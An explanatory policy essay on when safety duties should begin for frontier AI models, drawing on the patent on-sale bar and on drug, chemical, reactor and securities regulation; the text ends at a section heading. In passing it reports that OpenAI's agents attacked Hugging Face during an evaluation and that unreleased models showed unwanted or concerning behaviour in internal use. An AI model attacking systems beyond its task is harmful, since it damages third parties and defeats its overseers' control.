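# When a frontier AI model is far enough along for safety duties to begin

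## How a frontier model is developed, and what a trigger does

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have given the companies that build these models safety duties, such as telling a regulator about a model or testing it for dangerous capabilities. Many of the companies have also set themselves similar duties in published policies. Each duty needs a trigger, the event that makes it begin to apply. Choosing a trigger is fairly easy for a toaster, because the maker finishes it before selling it and hardly anyone outside the factory can be harmed before the sale. The choice is harder for frontier models because they do not follow that order.

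Staff at the US company Anthropic began using an early version of its language model Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came out with the model on 7 April. In April Anthropic gave a small number of partner organisations access for defensive cybersecurity work and decided against a general release. So for six weeks the model was trained and widely used inside the company but not on sale.

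Whether a safety duty applied in those six weeks depends on its trigger. A duty triggered by training had begun before February, and one triggered by first use inside the company began on 24 February. A duty triggered by outside access arguably began when the first outside pilot user logged in, though California's definition excludes access that a developer gives mainly for testing. A duty triggered by general release had not begun when Anthropic published its report.

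A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collected the little that companies had made public about this practice, and found that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release. In a more recent case, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited group of staff was using an unreleased model. OpenAI paused their access after unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

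### The stages

A developer starts by deciding how large the model will be, how much data it will learn from and how many chips it will need. These choices determine the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, the 10^26 operations that many US laws use as a cut-off would take ten thousand such chips about a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of that size would cost about $70 million, under optimistic assumptions about chip rental. Because so much money is at stake, companies estimate the compute before they begin training.

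Pre-training is the long main run, in which training software uses an enormous amount of data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so it can be stolen from this stage on. Post-training then turns the raw model into a usable assistant through further training on examples and rewards.

Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, throughout development, which complicates evaluation. Anthropic had several checkpoints of Mythos Preview and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. It ran automated tests for help with chemical and biological weapons on multiple checkpoints. Trials with human experts take longer, so the company used an earlier checkpoint for those and argued from the automated scores that the released model had comparable capabilities. That inference seems reasonable, but the experts did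 not test the exact model that the partners received.

At some point staff start to use the model for their own work. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts it with development, when a tool exists but is not yet used for real work. Internal deployment can be riskier than a sale because staff may have a version with fewer safeguards than any customer would get, and the model may have access that no customer could give it, for example to the company's private code or to the systems that launch new training runs. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that much of this was conjecture in 2025 because companies published so little.

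Outsiders get access to a model in stages. A few trusted partners may get early access, and the company may offer the model to customers before or after that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the possible release strategies. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but once it publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

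After release, the developer keeps modifying the model, and other companies may modify it too. EU guidelines treat all of this as a single lifecycle, which the European Commission says begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site. The original provider's later changes, whether made before or after the model reaches the market, are part of the same lifecycle and never create a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

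These stages can overlap. Anthropic's staff received the first early version of the model on 24 February, and the company changed how it trained the model at several points because of what the model did in internal use. Internal deployment therefore began before training ended. Kwon and Casper describe a less obvious overlap, in which a model gradually goes from being an experiment to being relied on daily. It can gain more permissions and uses each week, with "no single triggering moment". It can also be split into variants for different teams, each of which then changes separately.

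A last stage is just as hard to find. Even after the developer freezes the weights, the model can become more capable when someone connects it to new tools or lets it use more computation on each answer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models mentions both as reasons to update a model's safety report. So a rule that takes effect "when the model is complete" would leave the developer to decide what "complete" means.

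### Threshold, trigger and deadline

People often confuse three parts of a safety rule. The threshold determines who the rule covers, the trigger starts the duty, and the deadline is the latest time by which the developer must meet it.

One EU rule contains a threshold, a trigger and a deadline. PPC Land reports that providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations of training compute, or of their expecting it to. The threshold is that amount of compute, and the trigger is either reaching it or coming to expect that the model will. Crossing the threshold therefore also sets off the duty, which is probably one reason people confuse thresholds with triggers.

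California's SB 53 sets out who is covered separately from when each duty begins. It covers a "frontier developer", which the California Department of Technology defines as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, where "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every quarter. For a model in the position of Mythos Preview in March 2026, the quarterly duty can therefore apply before the duty to publish a transparency report does.

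A developer can also become covered late in a model's development. California counts the compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes towards the 10^26 threshold, so a developer that planned a smaller model could cross it during post-training, perhaps when staff are already using the model. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total (the largest ordinary case they knew of was about 14%). Developers have since come to use much more reinforcement learning, so this argument now looks weaker.

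Deadlines vary even where the trigger is nearly the same. According to Kwon and Casper, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Calendar deadlines can also delay disclosure. If staff start using a model the day after the company files a quarterly summary, the state may not hear about it for about three months.

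### What a duty can ask for

The duties themselves differ a great deal in what they cost and in how much the developer must already know. Most of them fall into six kinds:

- Notify a government that a model exists or is on its way. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 worked like this, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recounts: companies had to notify the government before they developed a model above 10^26 operations.
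- Secure the model weights against theft. A developer can do this without knowing exactly what the model is capable of, and it has to do it early, since protection that arrives after a theft is useless.
- Evaluate the model. This needs a model to test, so a plan is too early for it, though the developer can prepare the tests in advance.
- Publish a safety framework, test results or a report on a particular model. A framework can come before any model does. Results cannot.
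- Report incidents. The trigger here is something going wrong, at whatever stage, so the hard part is to define the incident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that such a system must also specify what a report contains, who files it and who receives it.
- Hold back, which can mean delaying a release, limiting access or stopping training.

The companies' own policies contain most of these. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found commitments to secure model weights in 11 of 12 policies and deployment safeguards in all 12. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. These counts are from December 2025, and at least one policy has changed since. Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026.

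Timing matters most for the duty to hold a model back. A company that must stop a release at the last minute loses money and time. If it must stop its staff from using the model, it may also lose the tool it is using to build the next one, so it has more reason to dispute that the duty has begun.

### Four tests for a trigger

Lawmakers and researchers have given more thought to thresholds than to triggers, but some of their criteria apply to both. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the state's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law covers them, how complex that judgement is, and whether anyone else can verify it. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants definitions that are clear and flexible, track risk, and resist circumvention. For a trigger, these criteria reduce to four questions.

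A trigger needs to come before the harm it is meant to prevent. Release is early enough to address misuse by customers, but too late to address theft of the weights or damage the model does while the company is training or testing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

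Triggers differ in how easily outsiders can observe them. A public release is obvious to everyone. A large training run is harder to spot, though Heim and Koessler point out that firms that rent out computing power can check how much a customer uses without seeing the details of the model. Outsiders can see almost no sign of internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of the models they use in-house. That would help, but regulators would still rely on developers for the information and could not ask about a model they did not know existed.

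Some triggers are easier for a developer to avoid or postpone than others. A trigger based on compute is relatively hard to avoid because, for a given method, training with less compute produces a weaker model. Triggers that depend on how a word is interpreted are easier to avoid. In California and New York, developers must review their risk assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" in-house, but Kwon and Casper note that neither statute defines the term. They also worry that if a model changes a little every day, the company could call each change immaterial and never report any of them. Delay usually costs a company sales, but it costs less if the company earns more from using its best model than from selling it, which Stix and colleagues expect to become more common.

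A company can comply with a duty only if it has the required information by the time the duty begins, which is a reason not to set the trigger too early. When a company has only a plan, it can report the expected compute and perhaps its security arrangements, but it has no test results. Some information appears only once people use the model. Before the first wide internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic held the model back for a 24-hour review, which it had not done with earlier models, and ran about a dozen kinds of assessment in parallel. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviour was discovered only later, during monitored use by staff. A full safety report due on 24 February would have missed it, but the company already knew enough to file a one-page notice that the model existed and that staff were about to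 use it.

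## The patent rule on sales: a commercial offer plus an invention that is ready

Since 1836, US patent law has had to settle how far along a product must be to count as being on sale, because an inventor who sells a product before applying for a patent can lose the right to one. Since 1998, judges have looked for both a commercial offer and an invention that is "ready for patenting". An invention can be ready on paper before anyone builds it, so the rule is a useful comparison for a model that exists only as a training plan.

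Lawyers call the patent rule on sales the "on-sale bar". In the version that most of the leading cases apply, nobody can patent an invention that was on sale in the United States more than one year before the patent application. The date one year before the application is called the critical date. A sale before that date makes the patent invalid, even if the Patent Office granted it years ago. Congress rewrote the provision in 2011 but kept the words "on sale", as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

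The current test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pfaff v. Wells Electronics, Inc.* (1998), which describes the patent system as a bargain. The inventor tells the public how the invention works and in return gets a monopoly for a limited time. An inventor who could sell for ten years before applying would profit for those ten years and then for a full patent term, and the public would learn how the invention works later. But inventors also need some time before applying to find out what an invention is worth. Congress allowed them none in 1836, two years in 1839 and one year from 1939.

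### Pfaff's drawings

Wayne Pfaff designed a socket for computer chip carriers after Texas Instruments asked him for one. He normally didn't build a prototype. When a lawyer later asked whether he had had a working version at the time, he said it was "strictly in a drawing" and that he had gone from the drawing to the tooling.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1980 | Pfaff starts work on the socket |
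| February or March 1981 | He sends detailed engineering drawings to a manufacturer |
| 8 April 1981 | Texas Instruments confirms in writing an order for 30,100 sockets at $91,155 |
| 19 April 1981 | Critical date, one year before the application |
| July 1981 | Pfaff has his first working sockets and fills the order |
| 19 April 1982 | He applies for a patent |

Pfaff applied in time if the filing period began with the first working sockets, but he was at least eleven days late if it began with the order.

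The trial court chose July and rejected the on-sale challenge. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, chose the date of the order because the socket was "substantially complete at the time of sale". The Supreme Court agreed that the patent was invalid but rejected that reasoning, because an inventor needs a definite date, which "substantially complete" does not provide. It also rejected Pfaff's argument that an invention does not exist for this purpose until somebody has built it. Alexander Graham Bell had applied for his telephone patent before he transmitted intelligible speech, and the Court had upheld that patent in 1888 because a good mechanic could have built a working telephone from his description.

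The Court set two conditions, both of which must hold before the critical date:

- **Offer:** "the product must be the subject of a commercial offer for sale."
- **Readiness:** "the invention must be ready for patenting." An inventor can meet this condition in at least two ways. One is reduction to practice, which for a machine means having assembled, adjusted and used it. The other is having prepared drawings or descriptions "sufficiently specific to enable a person skilled in the art to practice the invention".

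Pfaff met the offer condition when he accepted the order. His drawings met the readiness condition, as the manufacturer showed by building the sockets from them. The manufacturer first needed several months to make custom tools, but that delay did not change the result. So an invention can be ready before anyone has made it, even if making it will be slow.

The US government's lawyers had proposed a simpler test, under which a commercial sale of anything that embodied the later patent would be enough. The Court declined to adopt it because an inventor might keep developing the product after the offer.

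### What counts as a commercial offer

Texas Instruments had clearly placed an order, so the Court said little about what an offer is. *Group One, Ltd. v. Hallmark Cards, Incorporated* (Plager and Lourie, 2001) dealt with a vaguer approach to a customer. Frederic Goldstein, the head of Group One, had invented a machine for curling and shredding gift ribbon. In June 1991 he wrote to Hallmark that his company could provide the machine or the technology in return for a licence fee or royalty. Later letters did not settle the price or quantity. The trial court found that the correspondence was not a formal offer but was close enough to start the time limit for filing a patent application.

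The Federal Circuit reversed. An offer counts only if the other side could turn it into a binding contract simply by accepting it. Advertising may merely invite customers to make offers, and a phrase such as "I quote" suggests the parties are still negotiating.

A company can therefore do a good deal of marketing before the clock starts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Micrel, Inc. v. Linear Technology Corp*, the Federal Circuit accepted that Linear Technology, a chip company, had made significant efforts to commercialise a product before its release and had aimed advertising at customers, but still found no offer. The distinction between marketing and an offer is still not easy to apply. In the Federal Circuit's *Junker v. Medical Components, Inc* (2022), the parties disputed whether one letter was an offer or a quotation.

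A company can also pay to have its own product made without putting it on sale. The Medicines Company had no factory, so in late 2006 it paid a contract manufacturer, Ben Venue, $347,500 to make three batches of an improved blood-thinning drug. The batches had a market value of well over $20 million. A competitor, Hospira, argued that the deal put the drug on sale because it gave the company a stock to sell. The full bench of the Federal Circuit disagreed in *The Medicines Company v. Hospira, Inc* (2016). Ben Venue had sold its manufacturing services, while The Medicines Company kept title to the drug, and Ben Venue could not sell it to anyone else. The court held that building up stock does not put a product on sale unless the company also markets it, even if the stock benefits the company commercially.

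In the same opinion, the judges wrote that a new machine would probably be on sale if its inventor charged people a fee to use it, even though the inventor kept title to it. A standard software licence can also amount to a sale.

An agreement can be an offer well before customers receive anything. The Medicines Company made another firm its exclusive US distributor from February 2007 but kept the batches in quarantine until August. The trial court considered the agreement only "a contract to enter into a contract". On a later appeal, summarised in Justia's *Medicines Co. v. Hospira, Inc* (2018), the Federal Circuit held that the agreement was a commercial offer. It sent the case back because the trial court had not decided whether the agreement covered the patented invention, which concerned the new process.

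In 2001 the Swiss company Helsinn gave MGI Pharma, a Minnesota company, the right to market and sell its drug against nausea from chemotherapy, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Helsinn Healthcare S.A. v. Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc* (2019). MGI could distribute the drug only with government approval, as another law firm, Gibson Dunn, notes in *Helsinn Healthcare S.A. v. Teva Pharmaceuticals USA Inc* (2019). The U.S. Supreme Court's *Helsinn Healthcare S. A. v. Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc* (2019) settled that a sale can count even if the buyer must keep the invention confidential. Courts had read "on sale" that way before 2011, and the justices presumed that Congress adopted this reading when it used the words again.

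The rule treats testing differently from sales. In *City of Elizabeth v. American Nicholson Pavement* (1878), the Supreme Court protected an inventor who delays a patent application because of a "bona fide effort to bring his invention to perfection". The Court quoted this in *Pfaff* and added that an inventor may test extensively, even in public. An inventor who uses the invention for profit rather than as an experiment has no such protection.

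Companies often test a product while preparing to sell it, and judges can disagree about whether that work was experimental. In the *Medicines* case, the trial judge treated the three batches as experimental because the company had ordered them to validate its process. An appeals panel held that the company could not have been experimenting because the process already worked. The full Federal Circuit set aside the panel's decision and ruled that there had been no sale.

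### An inventor who does not know whether it will work

Pfaff was confident in his drawings, but Fred Chan, an engineer at Ford Aerospace, was much less sure of his method for keeping a satellite in position. A satellite corrects its position with small rockets, but uneven thrust introduces new errors. Chan proposed using data from earlier manoeuvres to compensate for the unevenness in advance, which would save fuel. On 19 March 1982, about a month before the critical date, Ford sent its customer a proposal with the steps of the method, Chan's rough drawings and an estimate of the development cost.

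Lockheed Martin later attacked the patent, arguing that the invention was ready because Chan had thought of every element of it by the date of the proposal. The trial court agreed, but the Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in *Space Systems/Loral, Inc. v. Lockheed Martin Corporation* (Newman, 2001). Chan had testified that he did not know whether he could get a stable control loop. He found out many months later, after his team had built and tested an engineering model, and Lockheed had no evidence to the contrary.

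A description enables an invention if it lets skilled people make and use the invention without "undue experimentation". The court held that an idea is not ready for patenting if the inventor must still develop and test it before writing such a description. Chan's method eventually worked, but later success does not make an idea ready on the day of the proposal.

In both cases, months passed between the description and a working product. Pfaff's manufacturer spent that time making tools, while Chan was still finding out whether his idea would work. Only a delay like Chan's means that an invention is not yet ready. Not all lower courts respected this difference. The legal scholar Timothy Holbrook complained that trial courts after *Pfaff* were treating an offer to sell a mere conception as enough to trigger the rule.

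### Carrying the test over to a model

The on-sale rule has no legal force outside patent law, and nobody seems to have applied it to frontier AI. But a statute could borrow its two conditions by analogy and start a safety duty once a developer has made a commercial offer of a model and the model is ready in the *Pfaff* sense.

The offer is the easier condition to apply to AI models. A chief executive who promises a stronger model by autumn has not made an offer that a customer can accept, and opening a waiting list would not change that. A contract that gives a bank access from September at a stated price probably would count. Under *Helsinn* it could count even if the contract was secret, and perhaps even if the model had to pass safety tests first, much as MGI's right to distribute depended on government approval. Most customers would pay to use the model through an API, which lets their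 software send requests to the developer's servers. They would never own the weights, but this arrangement is close to the Federal Circuit's example of a machine that people use for a fee.

Renting chips to train the model would not count as an offer to sell it, because a cloud company that only supplies computing power is in the same position as Ben Venue. If the company also gets the right to resell access to the finished model, it looks more like the drug distributor, and the agreement could be an offer.

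Internal deployment would mostly fall outside the rule. A company that uses a new model to write its own software benefits commercially, but under *Medicines* that benefit is not enough to trigger the rule. Paid work may be an exception. In an older case that the Federal Circuit discusses, a company kept its process for reconditioning worn metal parts secret while charging customers for the work, and it lost its patent. A developer that used an unreleased model to do paid jobs for clients would be doing something similar. But that case concerns a process, and it is unclear whether a model that does the work should count as a process or a product.

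Outside testing would normally be experimental. California and New York already exclude access that a developer gives mainly for evaluation. A paid "research preview" is harder to classify because the company collects both fault reports and fees. If the company would have charged the same price without the fault reports, the arrangement is hard to call an experiment.

### Whether a training plan enables a model

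The equivalent of Pfaff's drawings would be the complete recipe for the model, including the architecture (the design of the network), the dataset, the training code and its settings, and the plan for post-training. The person skilled in the art would be an experienced team at another developer with enough chips. The model would count as ready if that team could make it from these materials without doing research of its own.

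Some models could probably count as ready, in the patent sense, before training begins. If a developer plans a larger version of a model it has already trained, using the same methods, the run will be slow and expensive, but the team will mostly know what to do. Training then resembles the months that Pfaff's manufacturer spent on tooling. A plan built around an untried architecture or a new reinforcement learning method is closer to Chan's proposal, because the team might need months of experiments to find out whether it works at that scale.

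Suppose a developer signs the contract with the bank on 1 March, finishes its recipe on 1 May, starts training on 1 June and releases the model on 1 December. If the recipe is a proven one, both conditions are met on 1 May and the duty begins then, a month before training. If the recipe depends on a method that the team doesn't get working until August, the duty begins in August. If the developer doesn't sign the contract until November, the duty begins in November with either recipe, and staff may have been using the model for months by then.

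Most plans will probably be detailed in some parts and rough in others. A developer may know exactly how it will pre-train a model but have only a rough idea of the post-training. Plans also change, as they did with Mythos Preview, so the initial plan may not fully describe the model that customers receive. In *Pfaff*, the Supreme Court rejected the government's simpler test because an invention might likewise be developed further after the offer.

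Whether a plan enables a model also depends heavily on how the law defines the model. A patent's claims define the invention, and the inventor's description has to enable what they cover. A model has no claims, so the law has to supply the definition. If the law defines the model by its design, training data and amount of training compute, a detailed plan enables it almost automatically. If the law instead covers a model able to break into well-defended computer systems, the plan enables it only if a skilled team could follow the plan and reliably get that ability, and often nobody will know this before testing. For a trigger at the planning stage, only a definition based on how the developer makes the model seems workable.

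Many customers could buy a subscription to a company's "most capable model" while the next one is still in training. Whether the company has already offered them the next model depends on the contract's wording, as it did for the new version of the blood thinner.

### How far the analogy holds

The rule's main attraction is that a company cannot sell a product first and later escape the consequences by calling it unfinished. Pfaff accepted an order for 30,100 sockets before he had made one, and he later argued that the one-year period for filing a patent application could not start until he had. An AI company that charges for a "preview" or "beta" could make a similar argument about a model. The label would not help it under the two-part test, because judges would look at the contract and the technical documents.

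Those documents have dates, and a company decides for itself when to sign a contract. The Supreme Court relied on that control when it said that an inventor can understand and control the timing of a first sale. Its objection to "substantially complete" as a standard is, if anything, stronger for AI models, because developers keep changing them after release.

The on-sale rule protects the public from late patents, not from danger. An inventor who makes no offer can keep a finished machine secret for as long as he likes. Judge Learned Hand, whom the Court quoted in *Pfaff*, wrote that an inventor must choose "either secrecy, or legal monopoly". That choice is reasonable for a chip socket, since a secret socket harms nobody. But an unreleased model can cause damage during a test, and thieves can steal its weights. A safety law aimed at those risks would therefore have to drop the offer condition,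 leaving only readiness, which by itself never starts the clock under the on-sale rule.

Readiness is also much easier to judge in hindsight. The Supreme Court ruled on Pfaff's drawings seventeen years after he made them, when it could point to the sockets the manufacturer had built. A developer needs to know at the time whether its duty has begun. The satellite case shows that the answer may then depend heavily on the doubts of the people doing the work. A company that wanted more time could say, often truthfully, that its engineers were unsure whether the training run would succeed.

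Lawmakers could limit that excuse by treating a model as ready no later than the start of its main training run. By then the code has to be specific enough for computers to execute, so the company could hardly claim that it had no definite plan for pre-training. The analogy with drawings would then matter only before the run starts.

The comparison is weakest where it matters most for safety, in predicting what the product will do. Somebody who could build Pfaff's socket from his drawings could also tell what it was for and how it would behave, but a team could follow a training plan exactly and still be surprised by the model. Anthropic's engineers could hardly have predicted the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview from its training plan, since even their early tests of the model had missed it.

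A specification can therefore count as readiness for some duties. A developer with a proven recipe knows enough to tell a government that a model is coming and to protect the recipe from theft. Some rules already require reports at the planning stage, before any commercial offer. But even with a complete specification, the developer does not yet know enough to say whether the model will be safe to use.

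## Drugs, chemicals, reactors and securities: duties that begin before sale

A US drug company must apply to the government before it gives a new drug to the first human subject, which is usually years before it has anything to sell. Companies that make new chemicals, build nuclear reactors or issue shares also have duties that begin before a sale. The patent rule requires a commercial offer, so it doesn't cover a dangerous product that nobody has offered yet. These four regimes use earlier triggers, though this causes some delay.

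| Regime | First event that needs a filing | Standard wait | If the agency has not decided by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | First trial in humans | 30 days | The trial may start |
| Chemicals | Manufacture for commercial purposes | 90 days | Manufacture may not start |
| Reactors | Construction | None fixed | Construction may not start |
| Securities | Public offer | 20 days between filing and sale | Sales may start, though most companies give up this right |

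### Drugs: the first human subject

A company first needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a new drug on people, and later a separate approval to market it. Under section 312.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (title 21, part 312), a sponsor, usually a drug company, must apply for clearance if it "intends to conduct a clinical investigation". The application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order not to start, under section 312.40 (Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011)).

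To apply to start a drug trial, the sponsor must submit a plan for the trial, a description of how it makes the drug, and the animal and laboratory results that persuaded it the trial would be reasonably safe. A drug that exists only as a formula doesn't qualify because it has no such results. But the drug doesn't have to be in its final form. The FDA expects the manufacturing method to change during the trials and doesn't ask for final specifications until the end. AI developers also keep changing a model while they test it, so the FDA's approach seems a better precedent for them than a rule that applies only to finished products.

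The trials then grow in three phases. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people, phase 2 no more than several hundred, and phase 3 up to several thousand. A sponsor that wants to raise the dose or significantly increase the number of subjects must first send the FDA an amended protocol and get an ethics board's approval. If the change removes an immediate hazard, the sponsor can make it at once and notify the FDA afterwards. After the trials, the sponsor submits a marketing application with the results. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA 180 days to decide, unless the sponsor agrees to a longer period.

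Work in test tubes and laboratory animals is exempt from the first application. Part 312 leaves sponsors little room to extend the trial stage in the easiest way, by selling the drug and calling the customers trial subjects. A sponsor may not test market the drug, or unduly prolong a trial once it has enough data for a marketing application. It may charge subjects only with the FDA's written permission, and only if the drug costs so much that the trial could not otherwise go ahead. Even then, it can recover only its direct costs, and an independent accountant must approve the calculation. A paid "research preview" of an AI model would probably fail most of these conditions.

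### Chemicals: the intention to manufacture

Under section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company that intends to make a new industrial chemical for commercial purposes must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts (Code of Federal Regulations, *Premanufacture Notification*, sections 720.22 and 720.40). "Commercial purposes" includes making any amount of a chemical for an "immediate or eventual commercial advantage", so a company must file even if it will use the chemical only in its own factories.

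The TSCA rule also differs from patent law in how it treats hired manufacturers. The Medicines Company could pay Ben Venue to make its drug without the drug counting as "on sale" under patent law. Under TSCA, a company that hires an exclusive manufacturer must file the notice itself if it specifies the chemical and controls the amount and the basic process. A similar rule for AI would put the duty on the developer, even if it trained the model on a cloud company's chips.

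Much of the notice describes the company's plans. It must identify the chemical and give its intended uses, the most the company expects to make in a year and the likely exposure of workers. The company must submit all the health and environmental test data it has, whatever their age or results, but it usually does not have to run new tests first. If it starts making the chemical after the review, it must report that within 30 days of starting.

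EPA will tell a company whether a chemical is on the confidential part of its list of existing chemicals only if the company shows a "bona fide intent" to make it. The company must sign a statement, summarise its research so far, and give the likely manufacturing process and the month in which it expects to file its notice. A regulator could ask an AI developer for comparable evidence of a serious plan, such as a reservation of chips and a training schedule. But the chemical company must also supply an infrared spectrum of the substance, or other data that identify it. Chemists have therefore normally already made the substance in a laboratory, so the company is further along than an AI developer is before training.

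EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) explains that EPA must make one of five determinations about a chemical's risk during the review period. If EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start manufacturing at once. If EPA has too little information, it issues an order that limits or prohibits manufacture and can require tests that finish later. It can also extend the review by up to 90 days. Before Congress amended the law in 2016, a company could go ahead if EPA let the period run out. Now, under the U.S. Code, EPA normally has to refund the company's fee if it is late, but the company still has to wait for the decision.

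Section 720.36 exempts research from new chemical review if the company makes the chemical only in small quantities and solely for research and development. "Small" has no fixed limit and means no more than the research reasonably needs. A technically qualified person must supervise the use, and the company must warn people working with the chemical about any health risks it has reason to suspect. A company doesn't have to apply for the exemption, but if it claims the exemption, it bears the burden of proving that it qualifies, according to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*. The company may charge other researchers for the chemical but cannot supply it to consumers.

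In 1986 EPA had to remove ambiguities from an earlier version of the exemption that was then on hold, as its *Toxic Substances; Revisions of Premanufacture Notification Regulations* explains. Under the present rule, a company loses the exemption if any amount of the substance goes to a commercial purpose other than research, with narrow exceptions such as burning leftovers as fuel. The company must keep records for five years, and if it makes more than 100 kilograms a year, those records must show how much it made and what happened to it. Because companies don't apply for the exemption, EPA depends on inspections and these records to find abuse.

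If the same test applied to AI, a model would lose its exemption on the day staff first used it for ordinary business. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, that might have been 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company's public report. But a developer could argue that its staff were using the model to build the next one, which is research. The chemical exemption would partly support this argument, because it also covers research on "another substance" and product development. Copying its wording into an AI law would therefore exempt some of the riskiest internal uses.

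TSCA also has an exemption for test marketing, which resembles early access for trusted partners. In its application under section 720.38, the company gives the maximum quantity it will make, the maximum number of customers and the length of the test. EPA answers within 45 days and can attach restrictions. The company has to show that the test will not create an unreasonable risk. An AI developer could not show this by pointing to a small number of partners, because one partner's copy of a model could still cause a great deal of damage.

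### Reactors: permission to build and permission to operate

A company needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it can build or operate a nuclear power plant. According to the NRC, an applicant using the older two-step process, in part 50 of title 10, submits a safety analysis with design information and site data. Section 50.35(a) lets the Commission issue a construction permit even if the design is incomplete and some safety features need further research, as long as the applicant has a programme to resolve the open questions before construction is due to end.

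A design is enough to start the first review, but a construction permit does not allow the company to run the plant. Under section 50.35(c) (Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of construction permits*), the Commission cannot issue an operating licence until the company has submitted a complete final safety analysis report and the Commission has found that the final design gives "reasonable assurance" of public safety. The report also includes operating and emergency procedures, according to the NRC's guide to licensing. The Commission must then find that the company has built the plant as the application describes, under the U.S. Code's *Construction permits and operating licenses*.

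Under the two-step process, a company risks building a plant that it cannot use. Part 52 offers a combined licence, which authorises construction and, with conditions, operation. The aim was to resolve safety issues early and encourage standard designs, as NRC (2007) explained when it revised the rules. The applicant needs a more complete design at the start, and still cannot operate the plant until the Commission finds that the plant has met the licence's acceptance criteria. For some combined licences, a statutory note in the U.S. Code gives the Commission 25 months from accepting an application to make a final decision.

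Research reactors need licences too, although the Atomic Energy Act requires the Commission to regulate them as lightly as safety allows. The point at which construction begins is more contested. In the newer part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, construction includes driving piles and laying foundations for safety-related parts of the plant. The older part 50 rule has long excluded clearing the site, digging the excavation and making components elsewhere. A company can therefore spend heavily before construction legally begins. Similarly, if safety duties began with "training", an AI developer could buy the chips, build the data centre and run many small experiments before those duties applied.

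### Securities: the first offer

The Securities Act of 1933 has a trigger that resembles the patent rule's but comes earlier. Under section 5, a company may not offer its securities to the public until it has filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it may not sell them until the statement takes effect, which section 8(a) sets at 20 days after filing. Most companies add a clause that postpones that date until the SEC's staff have finished their comments.

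This law defines an "offer" much more broadly than patent courts do. Section 2(a)(3) includes any attempt to dispose of a security for value and any solicitation of an offer to buy one for value. Publicity that a patent court would treat as ordinary marketing can therefore break the rule, a violation lawyers call gun-jumping. A similar definition for AI might cover a waiting list or a chief executive's promise of a stronger model by autumn, though neither would put an invention on sale under patent law.

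The registration statement describes the company's business, finances and risks. A company can register shares with little more than a business plan if it makes that clear to investors. The SEC checks the disclosure but does not decide whether the investment is good. Disclosure protects investors because they can read about a risk and refuse to buy. People who would be harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack have no such choice, so disclosure alone protects them much less.

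The Securities Act has no research exemption, but section 4(a)(2) exempts private offerings. Ralston Purina, an animal-feed company, relied on that exemption to sell shares to hundreds of employees it called "key employees", including clerks and an electrician. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co.* (1953), the Supreme Court held that the exemption depends on whether the buyers need the law's protection, and that a company claiming it must prove that it applies. Ralston Purina had not shown that its employees had access to the information a registration statement would contain. An AI law could similarly exempt access by trusted partners only if the developer has given them what they need to judge the risk. The law would still need another way to protect everyone else.

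### Which regime a model resembles

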